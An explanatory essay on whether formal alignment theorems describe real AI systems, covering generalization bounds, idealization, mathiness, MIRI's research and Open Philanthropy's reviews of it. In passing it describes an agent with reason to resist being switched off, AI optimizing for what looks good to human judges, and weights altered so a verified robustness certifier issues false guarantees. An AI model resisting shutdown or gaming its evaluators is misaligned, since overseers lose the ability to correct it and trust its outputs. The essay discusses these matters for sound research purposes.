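# Checking whether formal results in AI alignment are valid and describe real systems

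## What can go wrong between a correct proof and a real model

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy that a system learns from. Much of the research is experimental, which means that researchers train a model, test it and report how it behaved. Other researchers define an idealized agent, learner or protocol and prove theorems about it. Some of these theorems describe agents that maximize a reward, some guarantee that an error stays below a certain level, and impossibility theorems prove that no method of a given kind can achieve a given goal. Even when nobody doubts the proof, researchers disagree about how much anyone can learn from such a theorem about the models that companies train.

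### From a system to a claim

An argument of this kind has four parts: a real system, a formal model of it, a proof about the model, and a claim about the real system. The modelling step represents the system with definitions and assumptions. The proof has internal correctness if the theorem follows from those stated definitions and assumptions. The interpretation step then turns the proved statement into a claim about the system. *Models in Science* (Frigg and Hartmann, 2025), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarly treats learning about a model and learning about its target as separate tasks, because knowledge of the model still has to be translated into knowledge of the target.

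A common formal model of an agent is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R, which assigns a number to each state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An optimal policy maximizes expected reward, usually with later rewards counting for less, as in E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at time t and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A trained policy is the behaviour a model has after training, and it need not be optimal for any reward function that anyone wrote down.

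Suppose a company trains a chatbot to give answers that people rate highly. A theorist might treat the conversation so far as the state, the next word as the action and the rating as the reward, and then prove something about the optimal policy. Anyone who then writes "so the chatbot will…" has taken the interpretation step, and has also assumed without argument that what was proved about the optimal policy holds for the trained one.

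Checks on mathematics mostly cover the proof. A standard author checklist in machine learning asks whether a paper gives the full set of assumptions and a complete and correct proof for each theoretical result. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) answers yes and points to its appendix. That answer can be accurate whether or not any real system meets the assumptions, because the checklist item doesn't cover that. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) went further than the checklist requires by stating explicitly that its three predictions about an idealized learner were motivation, not theorems about neural network training.

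Proof assistants have the same limit. These programs, such as Lean and Rocq, check each step of a proof mechanically, but they cannot check faithfulness, meaning how well a formal definition captures the thing it is named after. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) developed a Rocq formalization with the help of generative AI, then audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements himself for faithfulness to the mathematics he had in mind. His experiments used a separate Python implementation that the verified proof did not cover, which left a further gap between the theorem and the tool.

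A theorem can have a faulty proof and also fail to apply to the system it is meant to describe. The paper that introduced Adam, an algorithm for adjusting a network's parameters during training, included a theorem that the algorithm converges on convex problems, roughly those with a single valley to descend. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) recounts that later work found the proof incorrect. Even a repaired proof would have covered only convex problems, and the paper was about non-convex training.

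### Six ways the link breaks

Even with a flawless proof, the connection to a real system can fail in at least these ways:

- The conclusion needs an assumption that is false. The simplest guarantees about learning require independent examples, and successive words of a text are not independent.
- A definition misses the ordinary word it borrows. "Fairness" in a machine learning paper may denote a simple statistic of a model's predictions.
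- A reader takes "there exists" or "most" to mean "this one". Neural networks have parameter settings that fit the training data and get the test data wrong, but that does not mean training will land on one. (Theorems about power-seeking, which concern most reward functions in some class, invite the same misreading.)
- The theorem holds only in a limit of infinite data or computation. A learner that is certain to find the truth eventually may still be wrong on the day someone deploys it.
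- The bound is vacuous: a true guarantee weaker than what everyone knew without it.
- The formal model omits a variable. A safety check proved for exact arithmetic can fail on a computer that rounds.

### A true theorem with no information in it

The vacuous bound is worth working through, because nothing in it is false. Take a classifier whose parameters occupy k bits, so that training could produce at most 2ᵏ different classifiers. Draw n examples independently. For any one classifier chosen in advance, a standard result (Hoeffding's inequality) limits the chance that its true error rate exceeds its error rate on those examples by more than t. The limit is e^(−2nt²). Training might pick any of the 2ᵏ classifiers, so add up the chances to get 2ᵏ e^(−2nt²). Set that equal to a small failure probability δ and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − δ,

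true error ≤ training error + √((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

For a network with a billion parameters at 32 bits each, k is 32 billion, and k ln 2 is about 22 billion. With one million examples, we divide this by two million to get about 11,000, and the square root is about 105. (The choice of δ hardly matters, since δ = 0.01 adds only 4.6 to the 22 billion.) An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the theorem is true but gives no information about this network's error rate. To bring the term below 1, we would need a model that fits in about 360 kilobytes with the same million examples, or more than 11 billion examples with the same model.

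One solution is to count the bits in a compressed copy of the model. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a version of the theorem that weights the possible models in advance, with more weight on those that have short descriptions. To use it, one trains the model, measures its training error and the size of the compressed file, and substitutes both into the theorem. A huge network that compresses to a small file can then have a strong guarantee. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, used this idea to get the first informative bounds for language models, the largest with more than 800 million parameters. They counted a bound as informative only if it guaranteed a lower error rate than random guessing. This is stricter than requiring an error rate below 1, because random guessing over a vocabulary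 of V tokens (words or pieces of words) has an error rate of 1 − 1/V.

To compress their models enough to get informative bounds, Lotfi and colleagues trained them in a special low-dimensional form. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) observes that the necessary compression, more than a hundredfold, severely harms a model's performance. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) points out that the models with informative bounds write low-quality text, so it is unclear what the bounds reveal about better models.

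The assumption that examples are independent can also affect what a guarantee covers. Lotfi and colleagues satisfied it by treating whole documents as the examples. They also considered cutting the corpus into fixed-length chunks, as training commonly does because a document may be longer than a model can process at once. The same formula then gives a guarantee about drawing chunks from that one finite corpus, rather than about new text from the source the corpus came from.

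Later bounds apply to individual tokens. In a worked example, Finzi and colleagues bound the gap between a compressed model's expected loss and the original model's measured loss at about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). The bound is informative because the measured loss is around 2 nats and random guessing would give about 11. It covers the loss when each next token is drawn afresh but the text before it stays as it was in the training data. It doesn't guarantee how well the model will predict a conversation it has never seen, a limit that readers who remember only the paper's title could easily miss.

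### Why a false assumption does not condemn a model

A theorem with false assumptions can still be useful. An idealization is an assumption that researchers know to be false of the real system but make anyway to keep the mathematics tractable. Physicists reason about frictionless planes and point masses, and Frigg and Hartmann give the example of an ice rink with no friction, when real ice has a little. An idealization undermines a result only if the conclusion depends on the falsehood.

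The usual test is to relax the idealization and see whether the conclusion still holds. In *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, Luo and Chua (2026) trace the standard account to the philosopher McMullin and pair it with Earman's principle that an effect is not genuine if it disappears when the idealizations are removed. Their main example is Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, which ignored relativity although electrons in low orbits move at a non-negligible fraction of the speed of light. Sommerfeld's relativistic version refined Bohr's energy levels, predicted the fine structure of the hydrogen spectrum, and reduced to Bohr's model for slow electrons, which showed that Bohr's main results had not depended on ignoring relativity.

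Conclusions drawn about an ideal limit may not hold for any system near it. This can happen when a system's behaviour doesn't approach the ideal behaviour as the system approaches the ideal, which mathematicians call a singular limit. *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (Romer, 2015) gives an example from economics. Lucas and Moll had a growth model that relied on a hard-to-justify assumption about existing knowledge, under which growth settles at a positive rate γ. They claimed that an economy without the assumption, in which new knowledge arrives at some very low rate β, would be observationally equivalent. Romer took the two limits in both orders. If β is fixed and time goes to infinity, growth approaches γ. If the date is fixed and β goes to zero, growth at that date goes to zero. Every observation happens at some date, so the economies look quite different to anyone who measures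 them. Similarly, a guarantee that an AI system will "eventually" behave well may not describe its behaviour at any date when someone can observe it.

Murray's study is a good machine learning example of relaxing an assumption and finding exactly where it matters. The theorem behind it is about robustness. A classifier is robust at a given input if it gives the same answer for every input within a distance ε. A certifier is a program that issues guarantees of robustness. It compares the margin, which is the winning class's lead over each rival, with L·ε, where L limits how fast the margin can change as the input changes. If the margin is larger, no input within ε can change the answer. An earlier team had formally verified such a certifier on the assumption that the network computes in exact arithmetic, but real networks round their results.

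Murray searched for false certificates on three image classifiers and found them only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. He found none at the standard distances, though he acknowledges that a search that finds nothing is weaker than a proof. He then altered the weights of the handwritten-digit classifier by adding a constant of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the change almost disappears, and the certificates stay the same. In the rounded arithmetic that computers use, the errors grew by about six orders of magnitude. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but for 24 of the 9,549 certified test images Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. On altered models for two other datasets he refuted 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates. Assuming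 exact arithmetic was therefore harmless for ordinary models but failed against an adversary who controls the weights, and the certifier could not distinguish the two cases.

Some philosophers think the relaxation test is too demanding, because removing every idealization would require a complete description of the atom or economy being modeled, and nobody has one. Knuuttila and Morgan add that scientists usually start from simple models and build up, so there is no original complexity to restore. Potochnik argues that scientists mostly leave their idealizations unchecked. Luo and Chua accept that full removal is out of reach, but defend a more modest test that compares the model with a less idealized one, changing an assumption or two at a time, to work out the range of conditions in which the model can be trusted. This version seems right for AI, since nobody has a complete description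 of a trained language model either. In alignment research it takes the form of an assumption audit, in which someone lists a theorem's assumptions, finds which ones the conclusion needs, and checks those against real systems. A serious audit also includes a null baseline, which is the same check run on a system where the theory should fail, because passing the check is not evidence for the theory if every system passes.

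### Words, equations and mathiness

Relaxing assumptions does not help when the problem is a definition. Researchers who design psychological tests ask about construct validity, which is whether a test score measures the thing it is named for. The same question applies to formal definitions of "honesty" or "power". External validity is whether a result from one setting holds in another. Lipton and Steinhardt show how a single word can hide both problems. "Generalization" has a technical meaning, doing as well on test data as on training data from the same source, but people also use it for transfer from one population to another and for the step from an experiment to the world. They warn that conflating these senses leads people to overestimate current systems. They similarly criticize loose claims of human-level performance, such as a report of "dermatologist-level" skin cancer classification.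 The classifier had low error on test images like its training images, while dermatologists have to cope with circumstances that change unpredictably.

*Alignment via Generalization* proposes reducing alignment to generalization. A theorem about generalization in the technical sense would be welcome, but what people hope for from alignment mostly depends on whether the result carries over to the real world. The paper warns that success on the selected distribution does not guarantee success in the situations people care about.

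Romer calls the loose use of words alongside symbols "mathiness". In mathematical theory, he argues, words are tightly linked to equations, and equations to observation. Solow's growth theory tied the word "capital" to a variable, and the variable to national accounts and actual machines. McGrattan and Prescott's growth model has an input called "location", which has no unit of measurement and refers to nothing anyone could observe. They assume that a country's supply of location is proportional to its population, and Romer asks whether one more 70-year-old retiree adds as much location as one more five-year-old. He distinguishes mathiness from ordinary mistakes. A proof by Lucas required a certain fraction to be less than 1 when another formula on the same page made it greater than 1, and Romer calls that an oversight anyone could make. Mathiness worries him more because readers cannot easily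 tell it from real theory. Once it has wasted enough of their time, they stop taking any paper with equations seriously, and authors stop doing the work that real theory requires.

Lipton and Steinhardt complain that machine learning papers, including their own, use mathematics for show. Lipton recalls an experienced colleague telling him, in earnest, that a paper needed more equations to impress reviewers. Steinhardt cites a discussion in one of his own papers that had little bearing on the algorithm it accompanied but might make the paper seem deep. They call a theorem spurious when its conclusions do not support the paper's main claim. They also object to papers that cite the "no free lunch" theorem in passing to justify methods without guarantees, since the theorem does not rule out methods that have them.

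Mathiness is an easy charge to make, however, and it is only as strong as the critic's evidence that a particular word and a particular equation don't match. When Romer drew on a critique by Krusell and Smith in discussing work by Piketty and Zucman, Equitable Growth's *The Theory of Growth and Inequality* replied that Krusell and Smith's own algebra was disconnected from the real world.

A result that passes all these checks may still be irrelevant, meaning that it would not change what someone should believe or do about alignment even if it applied. Researchers fall into roughly three camps on relevance. The first judges formal work by what it clarifies, partly because, as *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) argues, nobody can run experiments on generally capable systems that do not exist yet. The second counts a theorem as evidence about real models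 only once someone has checked its assumptions in trained ones. The third wants to build AI systems so that the assumptions hold by design and the proofs apply.

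## The view that formal work should be judged by what it clarifies

Some theorists judge formal work by whether it clears up a confusion. They think a theorem about an agent that nobody could build can sometimes do this as well as a theorem about a real one, so they consider it a mistake to dismiss a theorem because its agents look nothing like the models that companies train. A result about markets is probably the clearest example.

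In AXRP's podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth describes a puzzle about the coherence theorems of decision theory. As he summarizes them, if a system makes trades and nobody can pump money out of it, then it is an expected utility maximizer, meaning that it acts as though it had assigned a number to every outcome and always chose the option with the highest average. This would suggest that any AI that others can't exploit must be maximizing something. But nobody can pump money out of an ideal financial market, so Wentworth asked what the market's utility function was. He eventually found a known result, the non-existence of a representative agent, which shows that even an ideal market need not have a utility function.

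A committee of two shows how this can happen. Ann and Bob jointly own one object and will trade it only if both prefer the result. Ann would rather have a painting than a piano, and Bob would much rather have the piano, so the committee refuses to swap either for the other. If it had a utility function, it would have to value the two equally, and would therefore accept the painting plus ten dollars in exchange for the piano. But Bob objects to that trade too, so the committee refuses it, and no utility function fits its choices. Yet nobody can pump money out of the committee, because both members prefer the result of every trade it accepts, so no series of trades can return it to its starting point with less money.

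A single unexploitable system that does not maximize expected utility, however odd, disproves the claim that *every* unexploitable system does. Nobody therefore needs to check whether trained models resemble this committee. Counterexamples like this are the best support for this view of formal work, because they show what we may not assume about an AI. A theorem meant to predict how an AI will behave still has to fit that AI.

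### What limited agents inherit from ideal ones

*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) defends a more ambitious claim, that problems that affect ideal agents also affect limited ones. Nate Soares was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does mathematical research on risks from advanced AI. A reviewer had objected that real agents will be heuristic reasoners, which use logic when it helps but do not rely on proofs. Soares replied that heuristics that approximate something unworkable probably won't work well either.

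He pointed to diagonalization, the technique behind Gödel's and Turing's impossibility results. For any program P that predicts what other programs will output and always gives an answer, one can write a program D that runs P on D itself, reads the prediction and does the opposite. P is then wrong about D. The argument doesn't depend on how P works inside, so P could be a theorem prover or a neural network.

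MIRI was interested in agents that build or modify other agents. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and is deciding whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. It would like to reason that the successor will do only what the successor has proved safe, and that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same proof system, the agent has to trust its own proofs in general. Löb's theorem shows that a system that can do ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this system proves S, then S is true" only for statements S that it can already prove, so the agent cannot endorse a copy of itself without checking each conclusion separately.

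It is less clear how much either result would affect a real system. A predictor can answer with probabilities, and a forecast of 50% is never badly wrong. People cannot prove that their own reasoning is sound, but they mostly manage without such a proof. One reviewer argued that reasoners would probably not have the problem if they judged their own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use. Soares agreed with most of this, but still thought that anyone designing heuristics for self-referential reasoning needs to know what separates reliable self-reference from the kind that fails.

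Another reviewer suggested ways around the Löb problem, such as giving each agent enough extra axioms to trust a chain of successors of any finite length. Soares answered that MIRI had no particular disaster in mind that such a patch would prevent. Its researchers imagined designing an aligned AI with a computer the size of Jupiter, and looked for obstacles they did not know how to overcome even in principle. If nobody can write the program with practically unlimited computing power, faster hardware and better approximations will not solve the problem. He thought the failure of self-trust was a symptom, and that treating it in isolation would teach them little about the cause.

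Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, described the kind of progress he expected in an email that Soares appended to his replies. People used to joke that they wanted AIs to have an off switch but that holding it might be dangerous. An agent that expects to achieve more if it keeps running has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference, which would adjust the agent's utilities so that it does not care whether it is switched off. Yudkowsky said Armstrong's first version failed completely, but he still counted it as a lot of conceptual progress, because a student who has seen it fail knows that the problem is open and that the obvious fix does not work. He expected the techniques that eventually matter to have simple cores that take about three paragraphs to explain, and he did not expect the complicated parts of MIRI's results to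 carry over to real AIs.

Another argument for formal work is that a theorem covers any system that meets its assumptions, including future systems that nobody can experiment on yet. This matters most if the first serious failure could be a catastrophe that leaves no chance for a second experiment. It matters much less if AI improves gradually enough for developers to find and fix each generation's failures before the next. In that case, data from real systems will usually deserve more trust than a theorem whose assumptions nobody has checked. How much someone values formal work therefore depends partly on how they expect AI to develop.

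### Definitions that hold up under pressure

Wentworth's own case for formal work, in the post *Why Agent Foundations?*, is about definitions. He retells a story about a Soviet nail factory that made huge numbers of tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded it for quantity, then made nails like lumps of steel when they rewarded it for total weight. The story illustrates Goodhart's law, which says that a proxy stops being a good one once people optimize for it. Wentworth expects the same trouble if developers train a powerful AI on human judgements of what is good, because the AI will produce things that look good to its judges.

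Wentworth disagrees with the many people who conclude that every definition is an imperfect proxy and will eventually break. His counterexample is an electronic device that leaks radio signals. Even if engineers make sure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside the device, a clever adversary can still learn something. Let the internal signal X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the leaked signal be Y = X². The correlation is zero because the cases −1 and 1 cancel, but anyone who sees Y knows whether X is 0, which is about 0.92 of the 1.58 bits of information in X.

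Engineers could instead aim for zero mutual information, which is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It is zero only if X and Y are independent. By a standard theorem, no processing of Y can increase what it reveals about X, so I(X; f(Y)) ≤ I(X; Y) for any function f. If the mutual information is zero, an adversary who has only the radio signal learns nothing from it, however hard the adversary works. Wentworth calls a definition like this the "True Name" of a concept, and he thinks that alignment needs True Names for things like goals, optimization and world models.

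One commenter on the post objected that nobody can confirm from a finite number of measurements that mutual information is exactly zero. Wentworth's answer was that small errors are harmless if they are small everywhere. Let u be the thing we want and v a proxy that is never more than ε away from it. Let x* be the best option according to u, and x′ the best according to v. Then

u(x′) ≥ v(x′) − ε ≥ v(x*) − ε ≥ u(x*) − 2ε,

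so optimizing the proxy as hard as possible costs at most 2ε. Goodhart's law needs a proxy that is badly wrong somewhere, usually far from the cases in which people tried it out. The commenter was not satisfied, since measurements alone do not give such a bound either. An engineer who knows how the device works may be able to derive one, but nobody has that kind of knowledge of a large neural network.

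The radio example also has a problem that better measurement would not fix. Let K be a secret random bit. Suppose the device's power consumption reveals another random bit P, and its radio signal reveals only whether K and P differ. The radio signal and the power consumption each have zero mutual information with K, but anyone who observes both can work out K. The engineers left power consumption out of their model of what the adversary could observe. That is a modelling mistake rather than a flaw in the definition of mutual information, and a True Name does not protect against such mistakes.

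*Why Agent Foundations?* concedes that people sometimes solve a problem without the right definition. Competition and reputation produced decent nails long before anyone had a theory of markets, and the one-time pad, an encryption method, was obviously secure before anyone could prove it. Wentworth answers that people also repeatedly ruined markets and broke their own encryption by accident because they could not tell which parts were essential. That is a good reason to want True Names, but a success in information theory is weak evidence that anyone will find one for human values, which may not have a compact definition.

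His demanding test for a True Name requires researchers to prove, "both empirically and mathematically", that systems which satisfy the definition also have the other properties that people expect of the concept. So even a strong advocate of getting the definitions right eventually wants to check them against real systems. He differs from people who want an assumption audit now mainly in how long he would let theoretical work continue before one.

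### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a programme on risks from advanced AI, had to decide how much to give MIRI. Its staff had found MIRI's research hard to assess because it did not fit into any academic subfield and few people had the background to judge it. So they organized one of the most thorough published reviews of theoretical alignment research.

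MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, addressed the problem of self-trust in HOL, a real theorem prover. The other four concerned logical uncertainty, or how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or refute. They were *Inductive Coherence*, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, an unfinished draft called *Optimal Predictors*, and a result on "logical induction" that MIRI had not yet written up. At the funder's request, the selection favoured work by newer staff, since the larger grant would have paid for more hiring.

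Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt (who later, with Lipton, criticised mathematics for show), Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. The funder also commissioned external reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Logical induction was still confidential, so MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and its relevance to safety. The staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss quality and relevance.

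Before the reviews began, Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked MIRI to predict the results. Soares gave a probability to each of three verdicts, "bad", "meh" and "good", and did so separately for the external reviewers, for the advisers' view of progress on MIRI's own agenda, and for their view of its importance for AI risk. In percent, and in that order, he wrote:

| Paper | External reviewers | Advisers on progress | Advisers on importance for AI risk |
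|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20 / 60 / 20 | 15 / 40 / 45 | 45 / 35 / 20 |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25 / 65 / 10 | 25 / 25 / 50 | 55 / 30 / 15 |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35 / 57 / 8 | a little worse than for *Inductive Coherence* | similar to *Inductive Coherence* |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40 / 35 / 25 | similar to *Inductive Coherence* | similar to *Inductive Coherence* |

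Soares's predictions were broadly right. Open Philanthropy reported that internal and external reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, and that *Optimal Predictors* got very mixed reviews. The exception was the HOL paper. Soares had given it a 10% chance of a "good" from outside reviewers, but its one external reviewer thought it was impressive work that relatively few computer scientists could have done. It had only one because people with the right background were hard to find. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and added that a supervised student would have done substantially more.

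The advisers also doubted the work's relevance. They generally did not believe that solving the problems on MIRI's agenda would be crucial for reducing the risks, although some thought solutions would help if anyone could find them. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Half of that period has passed, and the leading AI systems all use deep learning, so that outcome looks much more likely than it did in 2016.

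MIRI had told the funder in advance that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had time for much more discussion. If MIRI was right, the reviews are weak evidence. Suppose the chance of a lukewarm reception was 90% for poor work and 80% for good work. Lukewarm reviews would then raise the odds that the work was poor by a factor of only 9/8. But any research programme, good or bad, could use this defence against any critic. Soares seems to have recognised this problem. He wrote that the choice of problems rested on mathematical intuitions that are very hard to pass on, and that he hoped outsiders would find MIRI easier to judge as it built up a record of solving problems or failing to.

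Christiano was the most optimistic of the advisers and had thought about the subject the longest. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the alignment problem better and therefore see more clearly how MIRI's research could help. But he had also collaborated with MIRI, and people tend to spend longer on research they find promising. His optimism may therefore have led to his experience rather than resulted from it, and one adviser's case is not enough evidence to tell.

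Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years it had considered, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It made the smaller grant mostly for reasons other than the theorems. It wanted to support an unusual approach in case its own assessment was wrong, to bring more researchers into the field, and to reward MIRI for describing the alignment problem early and for the time its staff had spent on the review. It also hoped for better results from a second agenda, closer to machine learning, that MIRI had announced that May. Open Philanthropy's staff thought they could have defended any figure from nothing to $1.5 million.

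### What the reviewers objected to

The objections were mostly specific, and Soares answered them one at a time.

The external reviewer of the HOL paper liked it but pointed out that it had no case study. The paper was motivated by self-updating programs but didn't include a verified example of one, so the method might fail unpredictably at scale. It also lacked a checker that could run inside HOL, which the proposed application seemed to need. Soares agreed, and wrote that Kumar was already leading a follow-on project, which was going slowly because HOL itself needed work. He added that MIRI hoped to interest developers of verification software in tools for self-modifying systems, and that nobody there wanted to build AI out of theorem provers.

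A reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* wanted natural examples in which the paper's algorithm gives sensible probabilities and earlier methods do not. Soares conceded that the lack of them was a weakness and offered one involving Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, which has infinitely many axioms. One obvious way of applying Solomonoff induction, an ideal learner that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs, to mathematics treats those axioms as independent. If each had probability 0.99, n of them together would have probability 0.99ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. The learner would be certain that ordinary arithmetic is false, and it could never use the axioms to reason about anything else. The algorithm in *Inductive Coherence* gives all the axioms together a positive probability.

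This is a real defect in a well-known ideal, and the sort of confusion that formal work can expose. No working system is known to have it, because nobody runs Solomonoff induction. The same reviewer complained that algorithms that enumerate proofs take exponential time. Soares answered that in this setting "doubly exponential" mainly means "computable", which he counted as progress because the existing ideals cannot be computed.

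An internal reviewer of the same paper doubted that long-run guarantees were the right thing to study. The paper's property, which it also called uniform coherence, allows a system to be certain of something it has not proved, as long as it would correct the mistake with more computation. Such a system could be dangerous if somebody uses it before it makes the correction. (Romer made a similar point about growth rates, that every observation happens at some date.) Conversely, a system that misses a pattern can be safe if it estimates its own uncertainty accurately. The reviewer preferred work like the correction of Q-learning, a popular algorithm that learns how valuable each action is. Q-learning systematically overestimates these values because it picks the highest of several noisy estimates, and the highest is more likely than the others to be an overestimate. A later version, double Q-learning,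 corrects this bias and improved the performance of deep learning systems.

Soares did not dispute the value of that research. He expected the machine learning community to do it anyway, and he thought MIRI could add more by working on problems others would neglect.

One reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* objected to the proof. Part of it used an inequality that limits the chance that a random quantity reaches a fixed threshold, but the authors had put a random number in place of the threshold. The inequality can then fail. For example, if the threshold is the random quantity itself, the chance of reaching it is 1, so any limit below 1 is false. The reviewer also questioned whether certain variables carried more information than the proof allowed, and whether they formed a Markov chain, as the authors asserted without proof. The reviewer concluded that the paper had not established its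 main result, though the proof could probably be repaired with considerable effort.

Soares had said he would be quite surprised if the reviewers found serious technical flaws. In his reply, he called the proof "a bit lax" and reported that Jessica Taylor, one of the paper's authors, had posted clarifications about the variables and the Markov chain, but he did not mention the random threshold. Under MIRI's standard, a gap like this is a more serious flaw than the missing case study, because a theorem that is meant to clarify something has to be correct.

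The two sides were otherwise close on technical quality. Soares agreed that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor *Asymptotic Convergence* was particularly compelling on its own, and he agreed with pretty much all of a review that found almost nothing new in the second paper. They disagreed much more about relevance, which he traced to two of his beliefs. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about aligning smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He also thought basic research could change which kind of AI arrives first, with a shift as large as the one from expert systems to deep learning. Reading the papers more carefully can't settle either question, so better reviewers would not have resolved the dispute.

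### Logical induction and the 2017 renewal

MIRI valued *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* mainly as a pair. *Inductive Coherence* presents a method for assigning probabilities that respect logical relationships. If a reasoner knows that two claims exclude each other, their probabilities should add up to at most 1, even before anyone knows whether either is true. *Asymptotic Convergence* presents a method for learning from patterns. After seeing enough digits of π, a reasoner should think a distant digit as likely to be 5 as 3, although nobody has proved that the digits are evenly distributed. Soares reported that the simplest methods for these two tasks were incompatible, and that attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction.

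Logical induction treats probabilities as prices in a market. Every day the algorithm sets a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence in a growing list of mathematical sentences, and a share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence turns out to be true. Traders follow strategies that a computer can work out reasonably quickly (formally, in polynomial time). The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Suppose the market kept pricing a type of sentence at 0.3 when half of such sentences were true. A trader could make unlimited profits by buying them all, so a market that meets the criterion must eventually correct the price. Many other desirable properties follow in the same way, because a lasting violation of any of them would let some trader make money.

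Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues at MIRI proved that a computable algorithm meets this criterion. The algorithm is far too slow to be practical, and the criterion does not say how soon the prices become good, so the adviser's complaint about the long run applies here too. But the criterion answers a conceptual question much more satisfyingly than the two earlier papers, because it gives one definition of good reasoning about unproved mathematics from which both kinds of behaviour follow. Soares wrote in 2016 that progress on logical uncertainty had already led to some new ideas in decision theory, all at a very early stage. Those ideas were also theoretical, and MIRI had not been looking for practical algorithms.

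The logical induction result partly changed Open Philanthropy's mind about MIRI. In 2017 the funder recommended a grant of $3.75 million over three years, meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom the field regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in the area by then, and it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement.

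Open Philanthropy's advisers, on balance, still left it sceptical of the research, but it now thought there was a much more robust case that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". That can justify a grant, since a funder that makes many grants can include some that will probably fail. But it is a weaker claim than saying the theorems show how to align an AI, and it rests heavily on one expert's opinion.

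Dewey was less optimistic about MIRI's agenda at about that time than the size of the grant might suggest. He gave a mature version of the agenda a roughly 20% chance of significantly helping developers build aligned AI if researchers did little other alignment work, and about a 10% chance after allowing for that other work. He agreed with MIRI that the existing ideals of reasoning were unsatisfactory and that basic science often pays off in ways nobody can foresee. But he thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, which suited the methods developers already used.

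Dewey was also troubled by the lack of precedents. MIRI wanted a complete and principled description of how an agent should reason, and he could not find a case in which anyone had used such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system. The closest was AIXI, an ideal agent that combines Solomonoff induction with planning. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI had inspired their work, but he considered this a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI promised. MIRI preferred to cite Bayes, Turing and Shannon, whose theories engineers use all the time without implementing them exactly. Dewey said that trying to apply such a complete description to existing AI systems would be very informative, and that this was the most likely way for him to become more confident in the agenda.

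## The view that a theorem counts once its assumptions are checked in trained models

Some researchers would hold every alignment theorem to a standard like Dewey's. They treat a theorem's conclusion about a trained model as a hypothesis, perhaps a good one, and not as evidence, until someone has checked the theorem's assumptions in that model.

Critics of a theorem have to be just as specific. When one critic complained on an online forum about the field's mathematics as a whole, a commenter suggested that a more useful complaint would take one paper, list its informal assumptions, the axioms that formalize them, and the theorems that follow, and then identify a step that fails. The assumptions may be poorly justified, or a counterexample may show that they could equally have led to different axioms. The theorems may need a restriction that the paper never states. Even if the mathematics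 is sound and new, the result may not help with alignment. The critic replied with an example of the kind of gap he objected to, a well-known introductory text that invoked the halting problem without making clear whether it assumed that an AI is a deterministic machine.

### How an assumption audit works

The template is for a critic working with pencil and paper. An assumption audit adds measurement, and goes roughly like this:

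1. List the assumptions, including any that appear only in the proof.
2. Drop each one and look for a counterexample. If the conclusion survives, nobody needs to check that assumption.
3. Measure the remaining assumptions in the systems that the claim is about.
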